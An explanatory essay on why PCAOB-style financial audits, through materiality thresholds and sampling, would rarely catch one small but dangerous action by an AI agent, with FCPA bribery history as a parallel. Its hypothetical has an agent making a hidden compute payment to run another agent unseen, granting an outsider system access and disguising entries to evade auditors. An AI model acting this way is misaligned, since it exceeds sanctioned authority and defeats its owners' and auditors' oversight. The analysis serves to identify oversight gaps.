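# Why financial audits can miss a single high-stakes action by an AI agent

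## How a financial audit decides what to examine

In a financial audit, accountants from outside a company examine the accounts it gives to its investors. They look for errors large enough to mislead those investors, and they usually check only a sample of transactions because checking every one would cost too much. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as making payments, sending messages, or changing records, with little step-by-step human direction. It could make one small payment or sign one contract that does very great harm but barely changes the accounts. Whether an audit would catch that action depends largely on how the auditors decide what to examine.

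In the United States, auditors of public companies decide what to examine by following the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee audits. They first set the amount of error that would matter, then a lower amount for planning the work on each account. Next, they assess where errors are likely, pick items to test and evaluate what they find.

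### What the opinion covers

The audit ends in an opinion. In a favourable opinion, the auditor claims reasonable assurance, meaning a high degree of confidence but not certainty, that the accounts are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts report and what accounting rules require them to report. *AS 2105*, the PCAOB's standard on materiality, uses the US Supreme Court's definition of "material", under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

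Auditors therefore consider harm to customers or the public only so far as it would change an investor's view of the company. Suppose a company pays $4,000 for a dangerous chemical and records the payment under laboratory supplies. If the entry is correct, there is no misstatement, whatever anyone later does with the chemical. An auditor who signs a favourable opinion does not claim to have seen every transaction or judged whether the company's actions were safe.

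*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the adverse consequences of wrong decisions that people might make after relying on a sample. It says that when this trade-off does not justify some uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine everything, but that this is seldom the case. That seems right for the losses the PCAOB had in mind, which come from misleading accounts, but it is much less obvious for a single item that could do irreversible harm outside the company.

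### Materiality and tolerable misstatement

An auditor begins planning by setting a materiality level for the accounts as a whole. Materiality is in principle a judgement about investors, but the auditor needs a figure to decide how many invoices to examine, so the PCAOB requires auditors to set this level as a specified amount. To choose the amount, the auditor considers the company's earnings and other relevant factors. If smaller errors in a particular account would sway a reasonable investor, for example because of a conflict of interest, the auditor sets a separate, lower level for that account.

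The auditor then sets tolerable misstatement, the amount used to plan the testing of a single account (international standards use the related term performance materiality). It must be lower than materiality because errors add up. If materiality is $5 million and the auditor designs every test to catch errors of $5 million, two accounts could each contain an undetected error of $3 million. The financial statements would then be materially wrong even though every test worked as designed. The auditor therefore sets the amount low enough that uncorrected and undetected errors together are unlikely to reach materiality, taking into account past errors at the same company.

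Some events should make the auditor reconsider both amounts. One of the PCAOB's examples is a significant new contract that draws attention to a part of the business the company reports separately. If the amounts come down, the auditor has to revisit the risk assessment and change the tests as necessary. A contract can prompt these changes only if someone brings it to the auditor's attention.

Some facts, such as an illegal payment, matter to investors almost entirely because of their nature, not their size. The board tells auditors to stay alert for them but concedes that it "ordinarily is not practical" to design procedures to detect misstatements that are material only for this reason. This is probably the most important sentence in the standard for understanding how an audit can miss a small but harmful action.

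### How auditors set the amount in practice

The best-known rule of thumb sets materiality at 5% of pre-tax income, or $5 million for a company that earns $100 million before tax. Outsiders have had little chance to see whether auditors follow it. The UK and the Netherlands require auditors to publish the amount, but the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, decided not to. Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) used this difference as the starting point for experiments with professional investors.

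*Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) examines the materiality thresholds that auditors actually used to plan their work, which are normally secret. Choudhary was a research fellow at the PCAOB at the time, and the three researchers worked from documents that the eight largest audit firms had given to the board's inspectors. Their sample covers 2,150 clients and 4,284 client-years (one client in one year) from US audits that the PCAOB inspected between 2005 and 2015. Most earlier researchers had to infer thresholds from the errors that companies later disclosed or from the firms' policy manuals.

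The most common benchmark was five per cent of pre-tax income, but auditors varied substantially in the figure they started from (income, revenue or assets), how they adjusted it and the percentage they applied. The paper concludes that auditors do not simply apply a rule of thumb. It also warns against reading too much into a reported percentage, since an auditor may choose an amount by other means and then express it as a percentage.

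Differences in pre-tax income, revenue and assets together explain about 90% of the variation in the dollar thresholds auditors set. Auditors vary the weight they give each measure with the client's circumstances, such as its financial performance, so they are not just doing mechanical arithmetic. This flexibility helps less with small, harmful actions, because all three measures reflect the company's size and none reflects what its actions could do to anyone else. As a company grows, its threshold will usually grow too, and a payment of a given size falls further below it.

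The materiality amount auditors choose is also associated with how much work they do. Choudhary and colleagues call materiality "looser" when it is near the high end of the normal range for that kind of client. Looser materiality was associated with fewer audit hours, lower fees and smaller corrections proposed by the auditor. In extreme cases, it was also associated with more restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. These associations come from audits that the PCAOB selected for inspection because it thought they were more likely to be deficient. The researchers tested for bias from that selection and found the results reassuring, but they do not rule it out. The data are also more than ten years old.

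### Assessing risk and planning the tests

After setting these amounts, the auditor considers where an error of that size could arise. Inherent risk is the chance that an item in the accounts is materially wrong, before taking the company's safeguards into account. It is higher for an estimate of a lawsuit's cost than for a bank balance. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls, such as requiring a second person to approve each payment above a certain amount, would fail to prevent or catch the error in time.

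In a test of controls, the auditor checks whether the company applies such a rule and counts the deviations, meaning cases where it did not. In a test of details, the auditor compares individual items with outside or underlying evidence, for instance by asking customers to confirm what they owe or by counting stock in a warehouse. Auditors also use analytical procedures, in which they compare a total with the figure they would expect, for instance by checking the wage bill against the number of staff.

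A deviation from a control can occur without a misstatement, and vice versa. The PCAOB points out that a payment with no evidence of approval may still be properly authorised and correctly recorded. A payment may also pass through every approval step and still be entered in the wrong account. A test of controls is better suited than a test of details to detecting an unsanctioned action, meaning one that the people entitled to authorise it did not authorise, because it checks for approval. The separate audit of internal control, which US law has required of large public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, may still miss such an action. It covers only controls over financial reporting, and the PCAOB has auditors plan it with the same materiality considerations as the audit of the accounts.

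An appendix to AS 2315 shows how these assessments combine:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is audit risk, the chance the auditor is willing to run that an error as large as tolerable misstatement survives the whole audit. IR is inherent risk and CR is control risk. AP is the chance that analytical procedures and other relevant tests miss the error, given that it happened and got past the controls. TD is the chance that the test of details misses it too. The auditor judges the first four and solves for the last:

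TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

In one line of the PCAOB's table, the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at its maximum of 1.0. The company's controls would miss a material error about half the time, so CR is 0.50. Analytical procedures would miss it 30% of the time, so AP is 0.30. Then TD = 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.33. The auditor can plan a test of details that has a one-in-three chance of missing the error, because the other safeguards should already have caught most such errors. If the auditor can't rely on controls or analytical procedures, CR and AP are both 1.0, TD falls to 5%, and the test needs a much larger sample. If CR is 10% and AP is 30%, their product is 3%, which is already below the accepted 5%, and the test of details may not be necessary.

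The board offers the model as a planning aid, not a complete formula, and two of its simplifications matter here. The model covers only errors at least as large as tolerable misstatement, so it leaves out any action that causes a smaller error or none, however dangerous the action is. It also multiplies the risks as if they were independent. That is reasonable when different people keep the books, approve the payments and prepare the figures the auditor analyses. But in a business where AI agents make and carry out most operating decisions, one agent might do all three. A fault in that agent could then defeat both the controls and the analytical procedures, and the true audit risk would be higher than the model calculates.

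### Choosing the items

The PCAOB defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in an account or class of transactions to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. The population is the full set of items the auditor draws from.

Auditors do not leave every item to sampling. The auditor should examine individually any item for which, in the auditor's judgement, accepting some sampling risk is not justified. In principle, an auditor could select a payment on this basis because of what it bought, but the board's example concerns size. It refers to items whose potential misstatement could equal or exceed the tolerable amount. Firms have also interpreted the rule in terms of size. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) reports answers to open-ended questions from the sampling experts at the national offices of six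 large firms, including the Big Four. All six said that their firm's guidance requires or encourages auditors to test every item above tolerable misstatement separately.

Below that line, four of the six firms emphasised statistical methods for tests of details, mainly monetary unit sampling, in which the auditor draws dollars at random and examines the invoices they belong to. An invoice for $50,000 is therefore about a hundred times as likely to be selected as one for $500. This is efficient for finding overstated balances, but by design it makes small payments less likely to be examined. Most samples for tests of details had between 10 and 100 items.

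For tests of controls, the firms usually planned on finding no deviations, and the inputs they reported imply samples of 22 to 59 items. If 5% of all payments lack proper approval, the probability that 59 randomly drawn payments are all properly approved is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. An auditor who finds no deviations in 59 payments can therefore say with 95% confidence that the deviation rate is below 5%. If the auditor tolerates a 10% rate and accepts 90% confidence, 22 items are enough, since 0.90^22 is about 9.8%.

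This reasoning is sound for estimating a rate. But among 100,000 payments, a rate just under 5% would mean that nearly 5,000 lacked approval, and a sample with no errors or deviations is weak evidence about any particular payment. The PCAOB says the number of items in the population has "virtually no effect" on sample size unless the population is very small. If an AI agent makes ten times as many payments as the staff it replaced, this arithmetic gives the auditor no reason to draw a larger sample.

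The six firms used sampling less often for automated controls, presumably because a conventional program applies the same rule every time and a few checks will show whether the rule is right. Relying on a few checks would be risky for a control that an AI agent operates, since an agent may treat two similar payments differently.

### Missing an item and misreading it

An audit can fail because the sample happened to be unrepresentative, or for reasons unrelated to sampling. Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor reaches a different conclusion from the sample than the same test on every item would have given. In a test of details, the more dangerous error is incorrect acceptance, where the sample supports the conclusion that an account is sound when it is materially wrong. TD in the model above is the allowable risk of this error. The opposite error, incorrect rejection, mostly wastes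 time, because further work ordinarily leads the auditor to the right conclusion. Larger samples reduce sampling risk, and examining every item removes it.

Nonsampling risk is all audit risk that does not come from sampling. An auditor may examine a document and fail to recognise what is wrong with it. The procedure may also be unsuited to its purpose. For example, the PCAOB notes that asking customers to confirm recorded debts cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones. For the same reason, sampling recorded items cannot show that the records are complete.

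Better software does not remove the risk that an auditor will examine a harmful payment and fail to recognise it. Audit evidence is increasingly electronic, and the PCAOB has amended its standards to take account of that for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2024). Software can run some tests on every entry in a ledger, which eliminates sampling risk for those tests, but a $4,000 entry for laboratory supplies can still look ordinary. The PCAOB holds that good planning, supervision and conduct of the firm's practice can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level, and the appendix with the risk model assumes that they have. That may be reasonable for the kinds of error auditors train to recognise, but it is a large assumption for a payment whose danger is apparent only to someone who knows chemistry or computer security.

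The paragraph on nonsampling risk is the only part of AS 2315 due to change, so the definition of sampling and the risk model will stay the same. The PCAOB postponed the amendment together with QC 1000, a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work, and both take effect on 15 December 2026. In November the Securities and Exchange Commission approved some late changes to QC 1000 but kept that date (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*). The older text is therefore still in force in early December 2026.

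### Evaluating what turns up

When a test of details reveals errors, the auditor projects them onto the population. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines every twentieth item, 50 out of 1,000, and finds overstatements of $3,000. The auditor divides that by one-twentieth to get a projected overstatement of $60,000. The auditor then adds any errors from the items examined individually and compares the total with tolerable misstatement, leaving a margin for sampling risk. For an account of $1 million with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, a projected error of $10,000 would be reassuring, but one just under $50,000 would leave too little margin.

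Auditors need the same margin when they test controls. Two deviations in a sample of 60 is a rate of 3.3%, below a tolerable rate of 5%, but the board says the auditor may still conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is unacceptably high. By the binomial formula, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time even if the true rate were exactly 5%.

Projection gives a small error more weight than its own size would, but auditors do not always project errors. One expert told Christensen and colleagues, in their survey of sampling policies, that teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small. Firms also differed on whether a team may treat an error as an isolated anomaly and leave it out of the projection. One firm prohibited this. At another, teams did so in fewer than half of the cases where they sampled, and they did not have to consult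 anyone outside the team.

After the projection, the company's managers can record the correction that the auditor proposes or waive it. Regulators and others have worried that managers and auditors fixate on the amount of the error and overlook its nature. *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, examines this concern with data from inspected audits. Under AS 2315, however, the auditor must consider the nature and cause of each misstatement or deviation, and fraud ordinarily requires a broader look at its implications than an honest mistake does. A single small payment could therefore change the course of an audit, but only if the auditor examined it and saw something wrong.

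## One payment and one contract in an example company

This example uses an invented AI-run company, a business in which AI agents make and carry out most operating decisions, and its figures are also invented. The company earns $20 million a year before tax and makes 400,000 payments totalling $160 million, an average of $400 each. Its auditor follows the 5% rule of thumb and sets materiality at $1 million, then plans the test of payments with a tolerable misstatement of $750,000.

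During the year, one agent takes two unsanctioned actions. It pays $4,800 for computing capacity on an account the owners do not know about. It also signs a contract that gives an outsider standing access to the company's systems, at no charge. Both are high-stakes actions, meaning they could cause very large or irreversible harm, whatever the price. At $2.40 an hour for one AI chip, the payment buys 2,000 hours, enough to run an eight-chip server for about ten days. Someone could use that server to run another AI agent where the owners cannot see it.

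In the accounts, the payment hardly matters. It is 0.48% of materiality, and removing it altogether would change pre-tax income by 0.024%.

### The chance of selecting the payment

Suppose the auditor first checks whether payments have the required approval by drawing 60 of the 400,000 payments at random. Every payment has the same chance of being selected regardless of size, so the chance for the $4,800 payment is 0.015%, or about one in 6,700.

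The auditor then tests the amounts with monetary-unit sampling, which means listing the payments with a running total, picking a random starting dollar, and selecting further dollars at a fixed interval.

To set the interval, the auditor divides tolerable misstatement by a factor that depends on how much risk of missing an error is acceptable. For a 5% risk, with no errors expected, the factor is about 3:

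Interval = $750,000 / 3 = $250,000

Sample size = $160,000,000 / $250,000 = 640 payments

Chance of selecting the $4,800 payment = 4,800 / 250,000 = 1.9%

The last line holds because there are 250,000 possible starting dollars, and 4,800 of them lead to the selection of a dollar in this payment. The sample would always include a payment of $250,000 or more, but the company in this example makes none.

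The factor of 3 comes from the chance of missing every false dollar. If $750,000 of the $160 million is false, then 0.47% of the dollars are false, and 640 selections will include three of them on average. The chance of selecting none is about e^−3, or 5%. So if the agent had scattered 156 false payments of $4,800 through the year, worth almost $750,000 together, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of selecting at least one. The method works as designed, but it gives the auditor little chance of finding a single false payment of $4,800.

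A sample of 640 is also larger than the 10 to 100 items that Christensen and colleagues found was usual. An auditor who can accept a one-in-three risk of missing the error, as in the earlier example, needs to sample only about 235 items.

| How the auditor draws the sample | Payments examined | Chance of including the $4,800 payment |
|---|---|---|
| At random, to test approvals | 60 | 0.015% |
| By dollar, at the top of the usual range | 100 | 0.3% |
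| By dollar, accepting a one-in-three risk | about 235 | 0.7% |
| By dollar, accepting a 5% risk | 640 | 1.9% |
| At random, for a 95% chance of including it | 380,000 | 95% |

Random sampling is a poor way to find a single item, as the last row shows. To have a 95% chance of including a particular payment, the auditor has to examine 95% of all payments.

The auditor could check the approvals of the 640 payments as well as their amounts. The PCAOB allows such dual-purpose samples. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the auditor checks one dollar-based sample of spending for approvals, ledger entries and compliance with a law on prompt payment. Doing so at the example company would raise the approval test's chance of including the $4,800 payment from 0.015% to 1.9%.

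But the chance could also be zero. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, a chapter in a 2017 guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, explains that auditors do not have to sample every account. In one of its examples, a company buys $2 million of fixed assets, with $1.6 million spent on five large purchases and $400,000 on 400 small ones. The auditor examines the five large purchases and may decide not to sample the small ones if other evidence suggests they carry a low risk of material misstatement.

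Suppose the agent records its payment under software subscriptions, an account with a total of $600,000. Even if every entry in the account were fictitious, the overstatement would be below the $750,000 tolerable misstatement, so the auditor might reasonably leave the account untested. GAO's template for adding up the remaining risk at the end of an audit cautiously treats all untested amounts as 100% overstated. This gives a safe upper limit on the error in the accounts, but it does not limit what someone could do with the things the company bought.

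### What a clean sample of 60 leaves open

As the earlier calculation with 59 payments showed, a sample with no errors or deviations can only put an upper limit on the likely rate of deviations. In the PCAOB's example, 60 items with no deviations are enough for an auditor who can tolerate a deviation rate of 5%.

If the deviation rate p is 4.87%, a sample of 60 payments has a 5% chance of being clean, since (1 − p)^60 = 5%. For the example company, that rate means about 19,500 unapproved payments, and an auditor could follow the standard correctly without finding any of them.

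The true number is probably much lower, since a clean sample is far more likely when deviations are rare. But a sample of 60 payments will always be clean if there are no deviations, and it will still be clean 99.985% of the time if exactly one of the 400,000 payments deviates. A clean sample should therefore barely change the auditor's opinion about whether one bad payment exists.

Federal auditors face the same limit. GAO's manual gives a sample of 45 for tests of controls, based on 90% confidence, a tolerable deviation rate of 5% and no expected deviations. For tests of compliance with laws and contracts, it gives 32 items if the organisation's controls are effective and 58 if they are not. In the example company, a clean sample of 45 would still be consistent with almost 20,000 deviations at the 90% confidence level.

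Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose that independent auditors question AI developers' staff about work that AI has helped to produce, to check that the staff understand it. If 5% of projects would fail, 45 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 audits give a 99% chance. They mainly aim to detect a systematic loss of understanding, which random sampling suits, and they say that auditors need to rely more on warning signs when failures are rarer. For a single bad payment among 400,000, a 90% chance of finding it takes 360,000 random checks.

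An auditor could test the agent instead of its payments, by giving it similar tasks many times in a copy of the company's systems, but a rare failure would still be hard to find. In the agent tests reported in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), several tasks had no damage in eight runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the true damage rate still reached 36.9%. If an agent takes a dangerous action once in every 400,000 payments, the auditor would need about 1.2 million simulated payments for a 95% chance of seeing it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes more generally that observing even one rare failure can take an impractically large number of random runs.

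### From selecting the payment to recognising it

Selecting the payment is only one of three things that have to go right. The payment has to be in the records, the auditor has to select it, and the auditor has to see what is wrong with it:

Chance of detection = chance recorded × chance selected × chance recognised

Each chance assumes that the steps before it have succeeded. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the payment is in the records and a 25% chance that an auditor who examines it will recognise the problem. Both figures are guesses. With the sample of 640, the chance that the audit catches the problem is 0.90 × 0.0192 × 0.25 = 0.43%, or about one in 230. With the random sample of 60, it is about one in 30,000. Replacing both guesses with 100% would only raise the 0.43% to 1.9%, so the conclusion does not depend much on them.

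The 25% may well be too high. Suppose the owners let agents approve purchases below $5,000. The auditor finds an invoice from a real supplier, a matching bank payment, an entry under software subscriptions and an approval from an agent with authority for that amount. In GAO's example, a deviation is an invoice that no authorised individual has approved and initialled. An auditor who accepts the agent's authority would find no such deviation here, even though the owners never agreed to the account or to what the agent is using it for.

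A rule that agents can spend up to $5,000 is a poor guide to what the owners have sanctioned. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines an incident as a publicly documented event in which an AI agent, acting through tools, produced or attempted an effect outside the scope its operator sanctioned. The definition has no minimum amount of money, but to apply it to the $4,800 payment, the auditor would need a more specific record of what the owners had sanctioned.

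If the auditor notices something odd, the next step depends on whether the accounts are wrong. If the supplier never provided any computing capacity, the whole $4,800 is a misstatement. Under GAO's method, the auditor treats the payment as 100% wrong and projects that error onto the whole interval, which gives $250,000. With the usual allowance for sampling risk, the upper limit on misstatement is about $1.2 million, well above the tolerable amount, and the auditor would normally do more work. But if the company received the capacity and recorded it correctly, the misstatement and the projection are both zero, so even a dangerous purchase would cause less alarm than a harmless fake invoice.

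A missing approval would not necessarily change the result either. One deviation among 640 payments is a rate of 0.16%, far below the tolerable rate of 5%, so the auditor could still rely on the control. The auditor would also have to inquire into the nature and cause of the deviation, and that inquiry would matter much more than the rate.

Software that reads every entry in the ledger would raise the chance of selection to 100% and, on the same guesses, the chance of detection to 22.5%. But the 25% guess was for a person looking closely at a few hundred payments. If the software wrongly flagged just 1% of ordinary payments, the auditor would have about 4,000 of them to follow up and would find it hard to give each one the same attention.

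### A contract with nothing to select

The contract is harder to find because no money changes hands, so the company may have no reason to record it in the ledger. If it has no entry there, an auditor who samples from the ledger cannot select it, however large the sample.

Monetary-unit sampling fails for the same reason, since the contract contains no dollars to select. GAO's manual rules out the method when auditors do not know the amounts of individual items, and suggests they might draw items at random instead. Suppose the company has a register of 2,000 contracts and the auditor reads 60 drawn at random. If the agent entered this contract in the register, the auditor has a 3% chance of reading it, which is better than the chance of selecting the payment. But the agent that signed the contract may also keep the register. The auditor would then need a source outside the agent's control,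 as in any test for unrecorded items.

Auditors also read contracts because they look important. Under the manual, the auditor judges whether an inspected contract is significant, using factors that include complexity, uniqueness, public interest and whether the contract is outside the normal course of business. An auditor who read a contract giving an outsider permanent access to company systems might well decide that it was significant. However, someone first has to show it to the auditor. In most companies, the auditor can ask the managers and lawyers who negotiated the deal, but in this one, the people who answer the auditor's questions may never have heard of it.

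Auditors who rely on automated controls also test general controls, including who has access to the computer systems, and could realistically find the contract that way. If the contract gives the outsider access to the accounting system, the auditor may notice an unfamiliar user. But a financial auditor has much less reason to look at the customer database or the files that contain the agents' instructions, if the contract gives access only to those.

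If these general controls are effective, the 2017 guide allows a single test of an automated control for each type of operation. An auditor who treated the agent's approvals as an ordinary automated control could therefore test one payment instead of 60, despite the risk that an agent treats similar payments differently.

### Why price does not track harm

Auditors can use dollar amounts to find errors because an error in the accounts is itself an amount of money. Monetary-unit sampling also assumes that an item's error cannot exceed its recorded amount. GAO's manual explains that an item recorded at $1,000 cannot be misstated by more than $1,000. This is true of overstatements, so the $4,800 payment can overstate the company's costs by at most $4,800. The harm that someone does with what the payment bought has no such limit.

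Much of that harm would fall on people outside the company. If someone used the rented server to break into hospitals' computers, the hospitals and their patients would be harmed. The company's accounts would reflect this only if somebody traced the attack back to the company and made a claim it would probably have to pay, or if the company had to disclose the risk of such a claim. That could take years or never happen. The price of the server doesn't include the damage either, because the supplier charges for chips and electricity and doesn't know what the customer will do with them.

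An action can also cost little because it is only the first step. The contract costs nothing, but it lets the outsider copy data, change the agents' instructions or return a year later. The outsider takes those later steps, so they may leave no payment in the company's books. The contract's price is therefore a poor measure of the harm it could lead to.

Finally, accountants can usually reverse a wrong entry, and the company can often recover an overpayment. If an auditor misses a recurring error this year, they have another chance to find it next year, before the total becomes serious. But if the outsider has already published stolen medical records or the design of a dangerous pathogen, neither a correction nor a later audit can undo the harm.

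Statisticians call the underlying problem under-coverage. It can occur in importance sampling, a method often used to study rare failures, in which researchers draw more heavily from the cases where they expect failures and then adjust the results to compensate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* applies this method to language models and warns that the heavier sampling can give too little weight to some of the failures that matter. The estimate can then become very unreliable, even though the researchers are seeing more failures than before. Monetary-unit sampling works in much the same way but favors larger dollar amounts, so it under-covers dangerous actions that involve little money.

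### Would a catastrophe leave many traces?

One objection is that a $4,800 payment rarely causes a catastrophe by itself. An agent trying to do great harm would probably need more computing capacity, suppliers, messages and help, and each would give the auditor something to find.

If an agent spends a total of T dollars on a scheme through many small payments, the chance that the auditor selects at least one of them is about 1 − e^(−T/250,000). That chance is about 17% for ten payments of $4,800 and 95% for payments totaling $750,000. Splitting the same total into smaller payments does not help the agent much, because each dollar still has the same chance of selection. The auditor is therefore fairly likely to select at least one payment from a scheme that needs large amounts of the company's money.

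If the auditor recognises only one in four of the harmful payments that come up, the agent would have to spend about $3 million, three times materiality, before the chance of detection reached 95%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's chances are independent, so that missing the first payment doesn't affect the chance of catching the second. If the agent gives all its payments the same plausible description, an auditor who accepts one will probably accept the others too, and extra traces will increase the chance of detection much less than the formula suggests.

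Treating an odd item as a possible sign of others helps auditors. According to the 2017 guide, a misstatement with an unusual cause may still point to other unusual misstatements in the population. An auditor who asks why the company has an unknown account with a computing supplier could ask the supplier for every invoice on it. Finding one payment would then lead the auditor to the rest, so making ten payments would be much riskier for the agent than making one.

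The objection therefore holds when a harmful plan needs many steps, the company's records show them, and someone can connect them in time. It is weakest for the contract, since the outsider can carry out all the later steps elsewhere. It also fails when the company already has most of what the plan requires. A biotechnology company may already have a laboratory, trained staff and regular deliveries of chemicals, all properly authorised, so the only new step is one more order.

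Even if the agent leaves a long trail of payments, the audit may come too late to prevent harm. Suppose the agent makes ten payments between March and June, the harm occurs in July, and the auditor selects one of the payments the following February. By then, the auditor may only be able to help investigators work out what happened.

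## Bribes in company accounts

In the 1970s, US companies admitted bribing foreign officials, and Congress and the accounting profession had to deal with small payments that had done great damage. In 1975, the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed acknowledged paying at least $22 million to foreign officials and political organisations since 1970. Its sales were around $3 billion a year, so the payments would have been less than 1% of revenue even if Lockheed had made them all in one year. They still caused political scandals in several countries. In Japan, prosecutors arrested a former prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, and a court later convicted him of taking Lockheed's money.

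A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 1977 that more than 400 companies had admitted making questionable or illegal payments, worth over $300 million in total. Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) later that year.

### Disagreement about what was material

Companies had mostly kept these payments out of their published accounts. Hines (1979), in *An Investigation of the Materiality Decisions of Financial Statement Preparers, Auditors, and Users*, infers that auditors had judged most of them immaterial. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, apparently disagreed. It sued some companies and ran a programme that let others disclose their payments voluntarily. At meetings Hines attended, partners from two of the eight largest accounting firms said they were dismayed at having to disclose amounts that seemed immaterial.

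Hines tested whether the people who prepare, audit and use accounts agree about when companies should disclose illegal payments. He sent a questionnaire to 300 randomly selected people in each of three groups: preparers at the 1,000 largest US industrial companies, partners at the 15 largest US accounting firms, and chartered financial analysts, who represented users. The 31 questions covered political contributions in the US and abroad, bribes to foreign officials, and bribes between businesses. Hines also varied the circumstances, such as whether top managers knew about the payment or whether the money came from a secret fund. Respondents could say that the company should disclose the payment whatever its size, or only above a certain percentage of income or dollar amount.

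The groups' views differed on 27 of the 31 questions. The analysts disagreed with both the preparers and the auditors, who mostly agreed with each other except about bribes between businesses. Yet an earlier study by the Financial Executives Institute had found analysts and auditors very close on materiality in general, with analysts considering an item material at an average of 4.9% of net income and auditors at 4.8%. Auditors may therefore know roughly how large an error investors will tolerate but still misjudge how investors see a bribe.

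Hines had also expected each group to answer consistently when only the type of payment changed, but often they did not. He concluded that there was no basis for extending their answers to other kinds of illegal payment, and that an authority such as the SEC should issue guidelines. His respondents judged hypothetical cases nearly 50 years ago, and professional analysts may not think like ordinary investors. Even so, if auditors and investors disagreed this much about bribes when bribes were in the news, auditors today have little reason to trust their intuition about which of an AI agent's actions investors would want to know about.

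### A duty with no materiality threshold

The FCPA prohibits bribing foreign officials and also sets accounting rules that apply to every kind of transaction. A company with securities registered in the United States must keep books and records that accurately and fairly reflect its transactions "in reasonable detail". It must also have internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance, among other things, that its transactions follow management's authorisation.

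Neither duty has a materiality threshold. If they had one, companies could hide almost any bribe by mislabeling it. For example, recording a $50,000 bribe as a consulting fee leaves the company's total costs and profit the same as an honest description would.

The Act instead uses reasonableness as the limit. In 1988, Congress defined "reasonable detail" as the level of detail that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. The committee that settled the wording said it did not want to demand unrealistic precision and that companies could consider the cost of compliance. Harold Williams, then the SEC's chairman, had made a similar point about internal controls in 1981: "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds." A prudent manager would probably ignore a $5 error in petty cash but would want to know if a $5,000 payment recorded as a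 consulting fee had gone to a minister's brother.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999) explains how to apply this test to an error the company already knows about. The company and its auditor should consider how significant the error is, how it arose, what it would cost to correct and how clear the accounting rules are. Companies don't have to spend heavily to correct small errors, but leaving an error in place is unlikely to be reasonable if correcting it is cheap and quick. It is probably never reasonable for senior managers to leave a known error uncorrected in order to manage earnings. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Alert* points out that regulators can prove a lack of reasonableness much more easily than materiality.

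The SEC's staff generally accept insignificant errors that come from systems or recurring processes in the normal course of business. This makes sense for a conventional program that rounds a figure the wrong way, but it is less clear how it applies to an AI agent. If an agent gave a payment a false description to avoid attention, the company might call it a system error, although the entry would closely resemble the disguised bribes that led to the Act. Criminal liability requires that a person knowingly falsify records or evade controls, so prosecutors might struggle to bring a case if no human knew what the agent had done.

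The records duty might not cover the $4,800 payment in the earlier example. The agent bought real computing capacity and recorded it under software subscriptions, which is at worst a slightly inaccurate label. The duty to maintain controls fits better, because the owners never authorised the account. But that duty requires only reasonable assurance, and one unauthorised payment among 400,000 would not by itself prove that the controls were inadequate.

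### How a small misstatement can be material

SAB 99 is better known for its guidance on materiality. Some companies had been using supposedly immaterial adjustments to manage their reported earnings, and the SEC had promised to clarify how to judge whether such adjustments were material. The bulletin gives the views of the SEC's staff and is not a formal rule. The SEC's chief accountant said at the time that it contained nothing new but that companies and auditors needed the reminder.

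The staff start with a company whose errors together overstate net income by 4%. The managers and the auditor decide that this is immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff don't object to using 5% as a first step, but they say that relying only on a percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

An auditor also has to consider qualitative materiality, which means importance that comes from the nature of an item and not from its size. For example, a $2 million error is small for a company with $1 billion in revenue, but it matters a great deal if the company reports a $1 million profit when it actually made a $1 million loss. The staff say a small misstatement may also be material if it:

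- hides a change in earnings or a failure to meet analysts' forecasts;
- concerns a part of the business that the company has described as important;
- affects compliance with regulations or loan agreements;
- increases managers' pay;
- helps to conceal an unlawful transaction.

The list is not exhaustive. Most of its items concern how well the company is doing or what its managers stand to gain, which is understandable given the abuses the SEC wanted to stop. The item on unlawful transactions is the most relevant to AI agents, but it applies only if a misstatement in the accounts helps to conceal such a transaction.

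The staff also warn auditors not to assume that small intentional misstatements are immaterial. Intent does not make a misstatement material, but it can be strong evidence that it is. If managers deliberately move earnings by 2%, they presumably think investors will care about the difference. This inference would be weaker for an AI agent, which might disguise a payment only to keep someone from stopping it. Its intent would be a good reason to investigate but weak evidence that the amount matters to investors.

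Under AS 2810, the PCAOB's standard on evaluating audit results, an auditor may judge an illegal payment material even if it is too small to matter by itself, when there is a reasonable possibility that it will lead to a large liability or a significant loss of revenue. Suppose the example company had paid a $4,800 bribe to win a government contract worth $10 million a year. The bribe is far below the company's materiality level, but the auditor could treat it as material if there were a reasonable possibility that the government would cancel the contract after finding out. "Reasonable possibility" covers anything more than a remote chance, so the auditor doesn't have to think that cancellation is likely.

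This is probably as close as ordinary audit rules come to judging a payment by its consequences, but the auditor counts only those that create a liability or a loss of revenue for the company.

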